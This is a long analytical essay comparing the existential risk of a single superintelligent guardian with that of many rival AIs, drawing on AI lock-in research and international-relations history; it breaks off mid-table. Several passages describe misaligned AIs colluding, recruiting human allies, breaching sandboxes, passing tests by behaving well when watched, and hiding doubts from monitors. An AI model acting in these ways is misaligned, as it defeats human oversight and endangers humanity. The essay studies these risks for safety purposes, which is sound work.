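Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar assumption in their argument for many superintelligences, that one in ten is aligned. Suppose also that there are 20 of them and, generously, that one ally is enough to protect humanity. If their values are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%, compared with 10% for a single superintelligence.

If the same training methods determine whether all 20 are aligned, the chance is only 10%, and having many AIs doesn't help. If there is an 80% chance of this and a 20% chance that their values are independent, the overall chance is about 26%. The AISI investigation found that models from different companies failed in similar ways, which is some evidence of such a correlation.

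The misaligned AIs might also work together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states gain influence by joining coalitions, but 18 misaligned AIs could form a coalition without humans or their two allies. Siddiqui mentions security disclosures about AI agents that coordinated to breach their sandboxes, so some AIs have already cooperated against their developers' rules. AIs from rival companies might trust each other less easily than copies of one model would. Misaligned AIs could also look for human allies. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano expects an AI opposing human control could recruit people or play people with conflicting goals against each other.

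Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about war among the AIs, because it could kill humanity as a bystander. If the AIs' independent values gave humanity an 88% chance of having an ally, a single AI with a 10% chance of alignment would be safer only if the risk of dying in such a war were above about 89%. If the chance of an ally is only 26%, that threshold falls to 61%.

All these figures are for a single AI that won by chance, whereas a guardian's makers could test many candidates and reject those that fail. Suppose one candidate in ten is aligned, and a test passes 95% of aligned candidates and 5% of misaligned ones. A candidate that passes then has a 68% chance of being aligned. Raising that chance to 90% would require a test that passes only about one misaligned candidate in 85.

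A misaligned AI that recognizes a test can pass by behaving well. If one in five misaligned candidates did so every time, a candidate that passed would have at most a 36% chance of being aligned, and repeating the test would not help. Developers need other evidence, such as a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described rigorous safety cases, structured arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. A permanent guardian would need a stronger safety case than an airliner because it could not be taken out of service if it proved faulty.

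People may not get to decide how many superintelligences there are. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI ends up alone if its attack takes less time than its rival's lag behind it and the rival's defence combined. How long the AIs take to become powerful makes no difference, provided it is the same for both. If the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, a lone winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the chance of a lone winner is about 0.3%.

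More rivals make a lone winner less likely. A leader with a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals has a 66% chance of beating them all, if the outcomes are independent. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

If a lone winner is likely anyway, declining to build a guardian may just leave that position to whichever AI gets there first. Suppose there is a 66% chance of a lone winner, with the earlier 10% chance that it is aligned, and that otherwise there are 20 AIs, with a 26% chance that at least one is an ally. Humanity's overall chance is then about 15%, before counting any wars, compared with 68% under a guardian that had passed the first test. But if developers gave every superintelligence that test before releasing it, the chance without a guardian would rise to about 70%. In this example, careful verification helps far more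 than the choice between one AI and many, and a multipolar civilization could use it too if its members agreed to wait for the results.

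## Would a guardian, once established, stay stable and safe?

If the tests work and a guardian takes power with the goals its makers intended, the danger it poses from then on depends on its own hazard rate, g. Earlier examples set g at 0.01% per century, which means a guardian would last a million years on average. No human institution has lasted nearly that long, so the guardian's advocates need some reason to think an AI could.

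The most detailed argument for long-term stability is in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people with AGI could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

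### Preserving a goal

An institution first has to preserve an understanding of its purpose, and writing does this badly. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their thinking for us to know what they would have said about technologies invented after their deaths. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a software copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed a huge number of borderline cases with the institution's founders.

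Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies of each bit and regularly resetting them to the majority value. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, which is plausible for ordinary memory, and a computer corrects the copies daily. Over a billion years, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would accumulate about two million errors with three copies of each bit. With five copies, the chance of even one error would be about one in 10,000. Similar methods can correct errors in calculations, and duplicates on different continents would protect the data from fires and earthquakes.

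Error correction makes sure that a computer runs its programs correctly, but an AI running correctly can still change its mind. A guardian has to keep learning about the world. If its values are spread through its habits of thought, as they seem to be in humans, learning could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Reset AIs often to an earlier state that passed thorough tests.
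- Before an important decision, start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the situation, and have them discuss it.
- Let AIs that have changed little since their tests supervise those that have learned a lot.
- If some argument keeps making the copies disagree, keep all AIs away from it.

An institution very worried about drift could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. If nothing new ever happened, the AIs would never have to apply old goals to new situations. But permanent stagnation, the easiest way to make a guardian stable, could itself be an existential catastrophe.

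### Surviving rivals and disasters

Governments have fallen to invasions and coups, and have changed course because a leader died or a new technology favoured people with different values. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove all these causes of instability. AIs don't age, and if loyal AIs did all of an institution's essential work, from producing energy to commanding the army, no strike or mutiny could bring it down.

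The guardian could even assign a human-level AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and computing has been getting cheaper for decades. But such close surveillance is probably unnecessary, because the guardian mainly has to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a rival power, or leaving to settle parts of space it doesn't control. People could still change its policies by voting if its founders had allowed for that.

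Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilization mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants, and AIs could get through a few dark years on nuclear power. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, which leaves plenty of time to reach other stars.

### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden and colleagues' conclusion depends on two large assumptions: that people have solved alignment and that nobody outside the institution is strong enough to challenge it. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, and leave open whether anyone will build one or it would be good.

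Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could store its goals and resist disruption, and less sure about alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but say they cannot identify and exclude every possible source. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution could stagnate for that long and survive. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more.

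Their case is also about AIs of roughly human ability, which they expect to be easier to align than superintelligent ones, and a dominant institution could take its time because it wouldn't have to compete. A guardian, though, is superintelligent by definition. A human-level copy of the original AI might not be able to tell whether a much smarter successor had betrayed its purpose, so some of the precautions would work less well. A guardian could limit itself to human-level AIs, but then it would have to stop everyone else from building better ones.

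### How ten years can become forever

A guardian would not need all these safeguards on its first day. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a world government whose leaders can expect to keep power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a government lasts forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per period even as the periods get longer, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. Its chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, is 17%, and the chance keeps falling toward zero. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power.

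A guardian could start with a fairly high hazard rate and still have good long-term prospects if it kept improving. An authority that its founders meant to be temporary could become permanent without anyone planning it. MacAskill expects leaders to have strong reasons to take the first step toward such an authority, because very fast AI progress could bring new bioweapons and other upheavals, and widespread surveillance would help control them.

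The same process could also give people time to think. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the leading country could pause AI development for a month and then decide whether to extend the pause, or that a global convention could write a constitution that lasted only a year, after which the delegates would renegotiate it. One reader objected that a series of longer- and longer-lasting constitutions can also lead gradually to lock-in. Whether it does depends on whether people can still change their minds at each renewal. A permanent guardian would at some point have to remove that option, at least for its own authority.

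### A bad guardian would be just as stable

A guardian is stable if it keeps its goals and power, and safe if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe or let one happen. Error correction, loyal AIs and surveillance make a guardian stable whatever its goals are, since they only ensure it keeps doing what it was originally meant to do.

MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, the regime could have lasted indefinitely. It could have used every precaution Finnveden and colleagues recommend. If a copy had grown more merciful with experience, a fresh copy would have detected the change and reset it.

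More ordinary mistakes would survive in the same way. If a guardian's makers forgot to tell it that people should be free to leave the Earth, all its successors would have the same gap in their instructions, and comparing them with the original would reveal nothing wrong.

Stability can therefore increase the establishment risk while lowering the hazard rate. Suppose a guardian has a 10% chance of starting with disastrous goals, but people could overthrow a third of such guardians before the damage became permanent. The establishment risk would then be about 6.7%. Making the guardian impossible to overthrow would raise it to 10%.

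Hanson used to worry that a world government might decay, destroy civilization or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he decided that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values, which would be harder to get rid of than an incompetent one.

It might also be hard to tell whether a guardian was bad. MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced technology could design a population that sincerely supports the regime. A guardian with bad values could do the same, so a thousand years without protest would be weak evidence that it was serving people well.

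Moral reflection might correct some of a guardian's mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues think all institutions willing to think hard about ethics might end up behaving similarly. If so, a guardian that started with poor values might improve. But one that had banned philosophy to protect its goals would never find out that they were wrong.

### Tyranny without an outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks past tyrannies ended partly because other countries existed. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

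Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, but only military defeat ended it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while millions starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet system collapsed.

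Caplan argues that these leaders moderated their policies mainly because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. News of this always leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see it for themselves. A regime could protect its next generation of leaders by cutting off contact, as North Korea has done. But then it couldn't borrow ideas from abroad, and in the long run stronger neighbours would overwhelm it. A world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better society to compare theirs with.

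Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. Most of this gap is true by definition, since there can't be a world government while the number of countries stays the same. The 25% is more informative, though it is one economist's guess about governments run by humans. It implies that even someone very worried about world government thinks it would more likely than not avoid lasting totalitarianism.

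A guardian would remove even more of the limits on tyranny than Caplan's world government. It would have no successors who could lose faith in the system, though succession may matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. If so, most dictators must lose power in other ways, such as coups and revolts, which loyal AIs would also prevent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an online overview of the subject, lists obstacles such a regime has to overcome, including dominating much of the world and then eliminating outside competition and internal resistance. A guardian would have overcome these three from the beginning.

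On the other hand, a guardian might have no desire to dominate anyone. The regimes Caplan describes were brutal mostly because they wanted to turn people into willing servants, and they needed only a small part of that brutality to keep power. An AI built to prevent catastrophes would have no obvious reason to want willing servants.

Like a totalitarian regime, a guardian might not get bad news from its subordinates. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan blames this partly on officials who were afraid to report such news. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could watch its AIs for thoughts that showed doubt about its principles, and redesign any AI that had them. AIs trained this way might learn to hide their doubts, including doubts about whether the guardian was making a mistake.

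### What could still go wrong

Even a guardian with good goals and excellent engineering would face several dangers.

**Copies can share a flaw.** Voting among copies works only if they make different mistakes. If each of five copies independently misjudges a situation 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases, and adding copies soon makes this negligible. But if 1% of situations fool every copy in the same way, the majority will be wrong at least 1% of the time however many copies there are. For example, a false proof that a physics experiment is safe might convince them all, or a hacker could exploit a weakness they share. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about preventing attacks, because some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is centralized.

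**Unforeseen physics.** The universe is over 13 billion years old, and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. There may be rare natural events nobody knows about, or experiments with disastrous results that no current theory predicts. A guardian could prepare for the dangers it knew of and keep some reserves for dangers it hadn't foreseen.

An alien civilization might be stronger than the guardian when they first met. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which that meeting is probably billions of years away, so this risk matters little over the next few million years. If defence is much easier than attack, the guardian could keep its territory even if the aliens were stronger.

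**Slow corruption of purpose.** In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson points out that large software systems get harder to change as their parts become more interdependent, until their owners replace them. Legal systems also grow more complex and rigid. Nobody could replace a guardian, so it would have to renew itself. It could restore its original version, but that version would have to learn about a world its makers never imagined. If some people had become software, for instance, it would have to decide whether they were part of the "humanity" it was meant to protect. A wrong answer could be disastrous, even if the guardian had always tried to follow its instructions.

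Some critics think drift is unavoidable. *The control problem*, an online post, presents Forrest Landry's argument that error correction has practical limits and can't keep an AI aligned indefinitely. This is a minority view, but it could be right, since Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't exclude every source of drift.

Unforeseen physics and aliens would also threaten a multipolar civilization, so they raise both g and m and largely cancel out in the comparison. Shared flaws and corruption count more against a guardian. Rival powers can have them too, but their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

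### Why tiny rates matter, and why nobody can measure them

Even at a low hazard rate, risk accumulates over very long periods. The table shows a guardian's chance of surviving after its creation if the hazard rate is 0.01% per century, and the highest constant rate that would give it a 90% chance of survival.

| Time | Survival at 0.01% per century | Highest rate for 90% survival |
|---|---|---|
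| 10,000 years | 99% | 1 in 950 per century |
| 1 million years | 37% | 1 in 95,000 per century |
| 1 billion years | Practically zero | 1 in 95 million per century |

Whether g is 0.01% or 0.001% hardly matters over a few thousand years, but over a million years the chance of survival is 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. A 10% establishment risk reduces the 37% to 33%. In the earlier examples, a multipolar civilization's chance of survival is almost zero if its rate stays at 1%, and 98.6% if the rate halves every century.

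Engineers can't yet show that a guardian's failure rate would be low enough. They usually calculate very small failure rates by multiplying larger ones. If each of five storage sites has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail on the same day is one in a quadrillion, or about one in 27 billion per century. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance per century that the same faulty update wipes all five, the true risk is about 27,000 times as high as the calculated one. Nearly all of a guardian's risk probably comes from shared causes like this, and nobody has a list of them.

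Testing a guardian in real time would take too long. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate g is below 0.01% per century would require 30,000 centuries without a failure. Engineers could simulate that many centuries at high speed, but the simulations would include only the dangers somebody had thought of, and the guardian might realize it was in a simulation.

The uncertainty about drift is much larger than any of these small rates. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a guardian can eliminate drift, and a 40% chance that drift gives it a hazard rate of 0.1% per century. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 60%, nearly all of it from the case where drift is zero. To raise that figure, researchers would have to learn whether drift can be eliminated. Better hardware would make almost no difference.

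We can't estimate g from history either, because nobody has ever built a guardian. Even for human tyrannies, Caplan says there are too few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Human rulers have also faced different dangers. A guardian wouldn't die of old age or lose the loyalty of its generals, but a single software error could corrupt all the agents it governs through at once.

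## What do dominant powers and balances of power in history suggest?

Nobody has built a guardian, but many states have dominated their neighbours, and many groups of rivals have held each other in check. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about which arrangement keeps the peace better. They call the strongest states in a system its "poles", and describe the system as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on how many it has. Even a unipolar world falls well short of a singleton, because the leading state can't control all the others.

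### Peace through a leader or through a balance

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression spread so widely and lasted so long because no country took the lead in stabilizing the world economy by keeping its markets open and lending to others in a crisis. Britain had once done this but no longer could, and the United States was unwilling to take over. Every country benefits from such stability whether or not it helps pay for it, so a country will provide it alone only if it is large enough to gain more than it spends. Other scholars extended the argument to military security and called it hegemonic stability theory.

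The political scientist Robert Gilpin also tried to explain why leading states fall. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) summarizes his reasoning. A state expands as long as it gains more than it loses by expanding, and better transport and weapons help it hold distant land. While it stays ahead, it sets rules that most other states follow. But its techniques spread to other states, which eventually catch up. Gilpin thought that a great war had usually decided which state would set the next rules.

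A. F. K. Organski, who developed power transition theory, thought war was most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state, because a dominant state has little need to attack and weak ones don't dare to. Germany's rise before 1914 fits this well. The United States overtook Britain without a war, and Organski's followers explain this by saying that the United States was content with the existing order. That may be true, but it is easier to tell who was dissatisfied after a war than before one.

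Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that states have no higher authority to protect them, so they arm or form alliances against whoever threatens to dominate them, and that an evenly matched opponent is a good deterrent. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* notes that the two theories give opposite advice. Countries should seek parity with their rivals if Waltz is right, but if Organski is right, the leader should keep a wide margin and offer concessions to rising powers. Moul (2009), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, also considers a hybrid theory, in which parity encourages war because nobody can measure power precisely, so two nearly equal rivals may both expect to win.

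Waltz also thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with many, because each knows who its opponent is and can match it by arming, without relying on allies who might drag it into a war. There are also fewer pairs that could fight. Two powers form one pair, while six, about the average number of great powers between 1816 and 1945, form 15. If every pair had an independent 0.5% chance of going to war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 0.5% with two powers and 7.2% with six.

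Some pairs of powers are more hostile than others, though. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that a power with many rivals has less attention to spare for a quarrel with any one of them. If the only two powers in a system were 15 times as likely to fight as an average pair among six, the advantage Waltz saw in a two-power system would disappear. The same uncertainty applies to a civilization with several superintelligent AIs, so multipolar worlds could differ greatly in risk.

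### A world with one great power

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States without an equal. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this arrangement was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal. No other state would start a long rivalry with the United States, because none could hope to win it. The United States could also calm quarrels among lesser powers, since the side it backed would almost certainly win.

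Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but that is true by definition, and other wars are still possible. A government that the dominant state dislikes has no other great power to protect it, and can't be sure what the dominant state will do next. It may therefore try to get nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack first to stop it. It may also seize something small and misjudge the response, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained afterwards that "we don't have a patron anymore."

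If the dominant state withdraws, lesser powers may fight each other. Even if it stays involved, a war in one place can leave it less able to prevent wars elsewhere. Monteiro's example is the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, which began in May 1999 while the United States was busy in Kosovo. The example is doubtful because, as Monteiro notes, Pakistan had started planning the operation years earlier.

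Monteiro's figures seem to show that a unipolar world is the most warlike. A "great-power year" is one great power existing for one year. The last row is recalculated from the same counts.

| | Many great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
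| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The ranking depends on the denominator. In the multipolar period, each war is spread over about six great powers, several of which were usually at peace. Dividing by calendar years instead shows how often wars break out in the world, and by that measure the multipolar period is worst and the bipolar period best. Either way, there are only three periods to compare, and they differ in many ways besides the number of great powers, including whether anyone had nuclear weapons.

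Wohlforth (2012) replied that counting only the wars of the United States amounts to counting Iraq and Afghanistan. He thought the unipolar period was the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the 17th century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or a person's chance of dying in a war. He also doubted that a great power's backing makes small states safer, because alliances can spread wars and many scholars think Cold War rivalry made regional conflicts deadlier.

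Wohlforth's measures are more relevant to existential risk, because a war between great powers might end civilization, while a dominant power's war against a small state is very unlikely to.

### How many great powers are there now?

Scholars disagree about whether the unipolar period is over. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) measures power by the resources a state can use, and finds the world still closer to unipolarity than to anything else. The United States has the largest economy, the strongest military and most of the important alliances. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks 2023) argues that true multipolarity is many decades away, because every country except India has too few people to catch up with the United States and China, and India is too poor.

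Joshua Shifrinson, writing on the Cato Institute's website, agrees that the United States is the strongest country but calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* describes a shift towards two poles. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* notes that many people now count Russia as a third.

They disagree mostly about how large a gap counts as a difference in rank. By any of these measures, several states can still refuse American orders and survive, so today's world is a multipolar civilization in this report's sense. The American record is therefore limited evidence about a guardian. Monteiro says his theory stops applying once one power can control how all the others behave abroad.

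### Has war between great powers declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker collected evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run. If so, a multipolar civilization might be growing safer by itself. But a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a long quiet period may be luck. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states since 1823 and found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it statistically from chance. Tausch goes further in *War Cycles* (2007) and sees a cycle of global conflict since 1495 that the end of the Cold War did not break.

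Much depends on which wars one counts. There were two world wars in the 130 years from 1816 to 1945. If such wars came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since would be about 29%, so their absence proves little. But the same 130 years had at least seven wars between great powers, including the Crimean, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one would be only about 1%. (It rises to 2% if China was already a great power when it fought the United States in Korea.)

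Great powers probably fight each other less often than they used to. Nuclear deterrence may well be the reason, and the number of great powers may be irrelevant. The record is too short to show a trend in the very largest wars, which matter most for existential risk.

### Do balances form?

A multipolar civilization has to stay multipolar as well as peaceful. Waltz expected other states to unite against any power that came close to dominating them, as they had done "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But scholars developed this theory to explain modern Europe, so European history cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues therefore assembled eight case studies of other systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the Warring States of ancient China, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

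The study examined whether states had tried to balance power and whether power stayed balanced. It classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it. (Even Rome had neighbours it didn't control, such as the Parthian Empire.) A single power repeatedly came to dominate.

Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why resistance can fail. Suppose that four states would each lose 30 if a rival conquered the region, and that stopping the rival would use up 40. Together they would avoid losing 120, but a state that acted alone would give up more than it saved, so each may wait for the others. States may also disagree about who the real threat is, and help one conqueror rise by opposing another. An ambitious ruler can buy off some opponents and bribe officials in the rest. Each victory also makes the next one easier if the ruler can draw soldiers and taxes from the conquered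 land.

Even Europe may be a weaker example than Waltz thought. A letter in *Correspondence* (1995) disputes much of the historian Paul Schroeder's work on European diplomacy but accepts his evidence that states, taken together, do not balance. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* concludes that only a weak form of the theory is consistent with the evidence in four recent books.

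This is evidence against expecting a multipolar civilization to stay multipolar. Europe stayed divided partly because new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining the contest. A civilization that already covers the Earth has no outside powers left to join. On the other hand, ancient states had no nuclear weapons, which make conquest much harder because a weaker state can use them to deter a stronger one. Kaufman and colleagues also studied whether balances form, not whether they prevent wars, so a failed balance in their cases doesn't necessarily mean a more violent world.

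The multipolar hazard rate could be much higher if it includes the risk that one power takes permanent control. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this per century, and that half of such takeovers are existential catastrophes because nobody designed the winner to protect humanity. If the other hazards come to 1% per century, a guardian with a 10% establishment risk would break even after about three centuries instead of 11. The 5% and the one-half are invented, but a comparison that assumes the multipolar world will stay multipolar without any effort understates its risk.

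### What rivalry gave Europe

Europe may also have benefited greatly from failing to unite. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the modern world grew rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. China's rulers repeatedly reunified their country, and a single court could end a whole line of exploration, as the Ming court did when it stopped its ocean voyages in the 15th century. In Europe, Columbus could take his plan to Spain after Portugal rejected it. European kings who fell behind in ships, guns or finance could lose their thrones, which gave kings a reason to tolerate inventive and troublesome people.

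Europe's states also fought each other constantly and conquered much of the rest of the world. Europeans could survive centuries of war because their weapons could not end civilization. Scheidel's argument is therefore stronger evidence that plurality makes a civilization inventive than that it makes a civilization safe. A superintelligent guardian might do much of the inventing itself, but people under it would have nowhere else to take an idea it rejected.

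### Is a world state coming anyway?

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that rivalry between states will eventually abolish itself, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. People and groups want others to recognize them as equals with rights, and will fight for it. Meanwhile their rivalry keeps producing more destructive weapons, which make fighting harder to bear. Wendt describes five stages:

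1. States treat each other as enemies with no rights.
2. They recognize each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They give up war among themselves.
4. They defend each other against any aggressor.
5. They hand the right to use force to a world state.

Wendt thinks the fourth stage, which would satisfy many liberals, is unstable because a sovereign state could still leave and rearm, so everyone's safety would depend on its goodwill. The great powers have the most to lose and would resist longest, but the spread of dangerous weapons would let small states and groups threaten them until they gave in.

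Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little in human affairs is inevitable, because people can choose otherwise. Wendt's argument also has an important gap. He suggests that painful memories, perhaps of a regional nuclear war, could push states towards union, but a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

If Wendt's timing is right, a multipolar civilization might have to last only one or two centuries before a world state replaced it. At an existential risk of 1% per century, its cumulative risk over that period would be only 1 to 2%, compared with 10.5% for a guardian with an establishment risk of 10%. At the 8.7% per century derived from Ord's estimates, the cumulative risk would be 9 to 17%, and waiting would no longer be clearly better. The world state would have its own risks, but people could presumably correct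 it more easily than a superintelligence.

Wendt also expects any world empire that denies its subjects recognition to break up, because they will keep trying to leave. East Asia offers some support for the idea that acceptance helps an order last. In Kaufman and colleagues' book, David Kang attributes the stability of the region's long hierarchy under China to ideas and trade as well as to China's power. People under an unwelcome guardian might also keep trying to leave, but its loyal AIs could stop them. Acceptance would then matter most before the guardian was in place, when opponents could still sabotage the project to build it.

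### How far the analogy reaches

The decline of past hegemons is very weak evidence of how long a guardian would last. Rivals copied their methods, distant provinces cost more to hold than they were worth, and generals and governors had ambitions of their own. Monteiro adds that a dominant state may withdraw when its wars exhaust it or its citizens turn against the wars. A guardian might face none of these pressures, whether its goals were good or bad.

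Wohlforth's mechanism for peace offers the most direct historical support for a guardian, and it should work better under a guardian than it did under the United States. A state that must concentrate on one war may neglect another, and its voters may lose interest in keeping order abroad. A guardian could watch every region at once and prevent lesser powers from getting the weapons that make their wars dangerous to everyone else.

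Organski's warning about transitions applies at least as strongly to creating a guardian, and it counts against doing so. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. Rivals would see the gap opening and might attack while they still had a chance. A faster rise would give them less time to attack, but it would also leave less time for the concessions that Organski's theory recommends. If the chance of war were 2% per year during the transition, the total chance would be about 45% over 30 years and 4% over two.

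Monteiro's argument applies to a guardian in an altered form. Small states armed themselves against the United States because they could not be sure how it would use its freedom of action. People would have even more reason to worry about a guardian's intentions but could not arm against it. Resistance would be hopeless, so wars would be rare whether the guardian treated people well or badly. Peace under a guardian would therefore be much weaker evidence of good government than peace among states able to fight.

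## Whose failures could be undone?

Two worlds can suffer disasters equally often and still differ in existential risk, because only permanent losses count towards it. A multipolar civilization can repair some failures in ways that a guardian's world could not, but these methods don't work against every kind of disaster. A guardian might also fail in ways that do little harm.

### When one state among many goes wrong

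Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system:

- Competing states may overtake it.
- Other states may invade or intervene.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Science and technology from elsewhere may eventually reach it.
- More successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

Invasion has ended some of the worst regimes. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years and might have killed many more if Vietnam had not driven them from power in 1979. Emigration can help too. Millions of people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall, and the regime fell soon after others found a way out through Hungary in 1989.

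These remedies are slow, and sometimes they fail. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although South Korea is free and far richer. Defeating Nazi Germany took a world war. Other states may have to leave a nuclear-armed tyranny alone, because invading it could spread the disaster to the rest of the world.

None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton, because it would have no competitors or neighbours and its people would have nowhere to go. The internal variety that Bostrom suggests would let people leave a badly run region for a better one, but it wouldn't correct the guardian's own mistakes.

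### Failures that leave no outsiders

Everything on Bostrom's list depends on some other state remaining intact. An engineered pandemic, a runaway AI or a total war could destroy every country at once, and then having 200 countries would be no better than having one. Having many countries therefore protects better against bad governments than against the technologies that worry most researchers.

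A guardian might fail by ceasing to act. If a fault shut it down, the world would become multipolar again, with roughly the dangers it would have faced without one. If 99 out of 100 failures were harmless, a guardian that failed at a rate of 1% per century could still have the existential hazard rate of 0.01% used in earlier examples. But a sudden shutdown would be dangerous if people had given up their own defences because the guardian made them unnecessary. It might also set off a race to replace the guardian.

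*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI, uses "strict" only for harms that no later action could repair. It suggests there may be few ways to reach an extinction-level outcome. This is only mildly reassuring, because one likely way would be enough. The next table sorts some possible failures of both worlds.

| Failure | Reach | Can people undo it? | Suffering |
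|---|---|---|---|
| One state becomes a tyranny | One country, sometimes its neighbours | Usually, within decades | Severe |
| A nuclear war leaves survivors | Most of the world | Probably, over centuries or millennia | Enormous, but it ends |
| A plague or a hostile AI kills everyone | Everyone | No | Probably brief |
| A guardian stops acting | Everyone | Yes, if other defences remain | Perhaps little |
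| A guardian halts progress but treats people well | Everyone | No | Little |
| A guardian or a conquering state is cruel forever | Everyone | No | Could exceed anything in history |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it loses all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic way of regaining it, even if people stay healthy and rich. By that standard, a guardian that worked as intended might be an existential catastrophe from its first day, unless people could still change its goals. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the loss must also curtail humanity's potential, and acknowledge that judging this depends partly on which kinds of influence one thinks matter.

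### Would survivors rebuild?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. Here "collapse" means that industrial farming, water, power, government and other critical systems fail almost everywhere for more than six months. Rodriguez considers three cases:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
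|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
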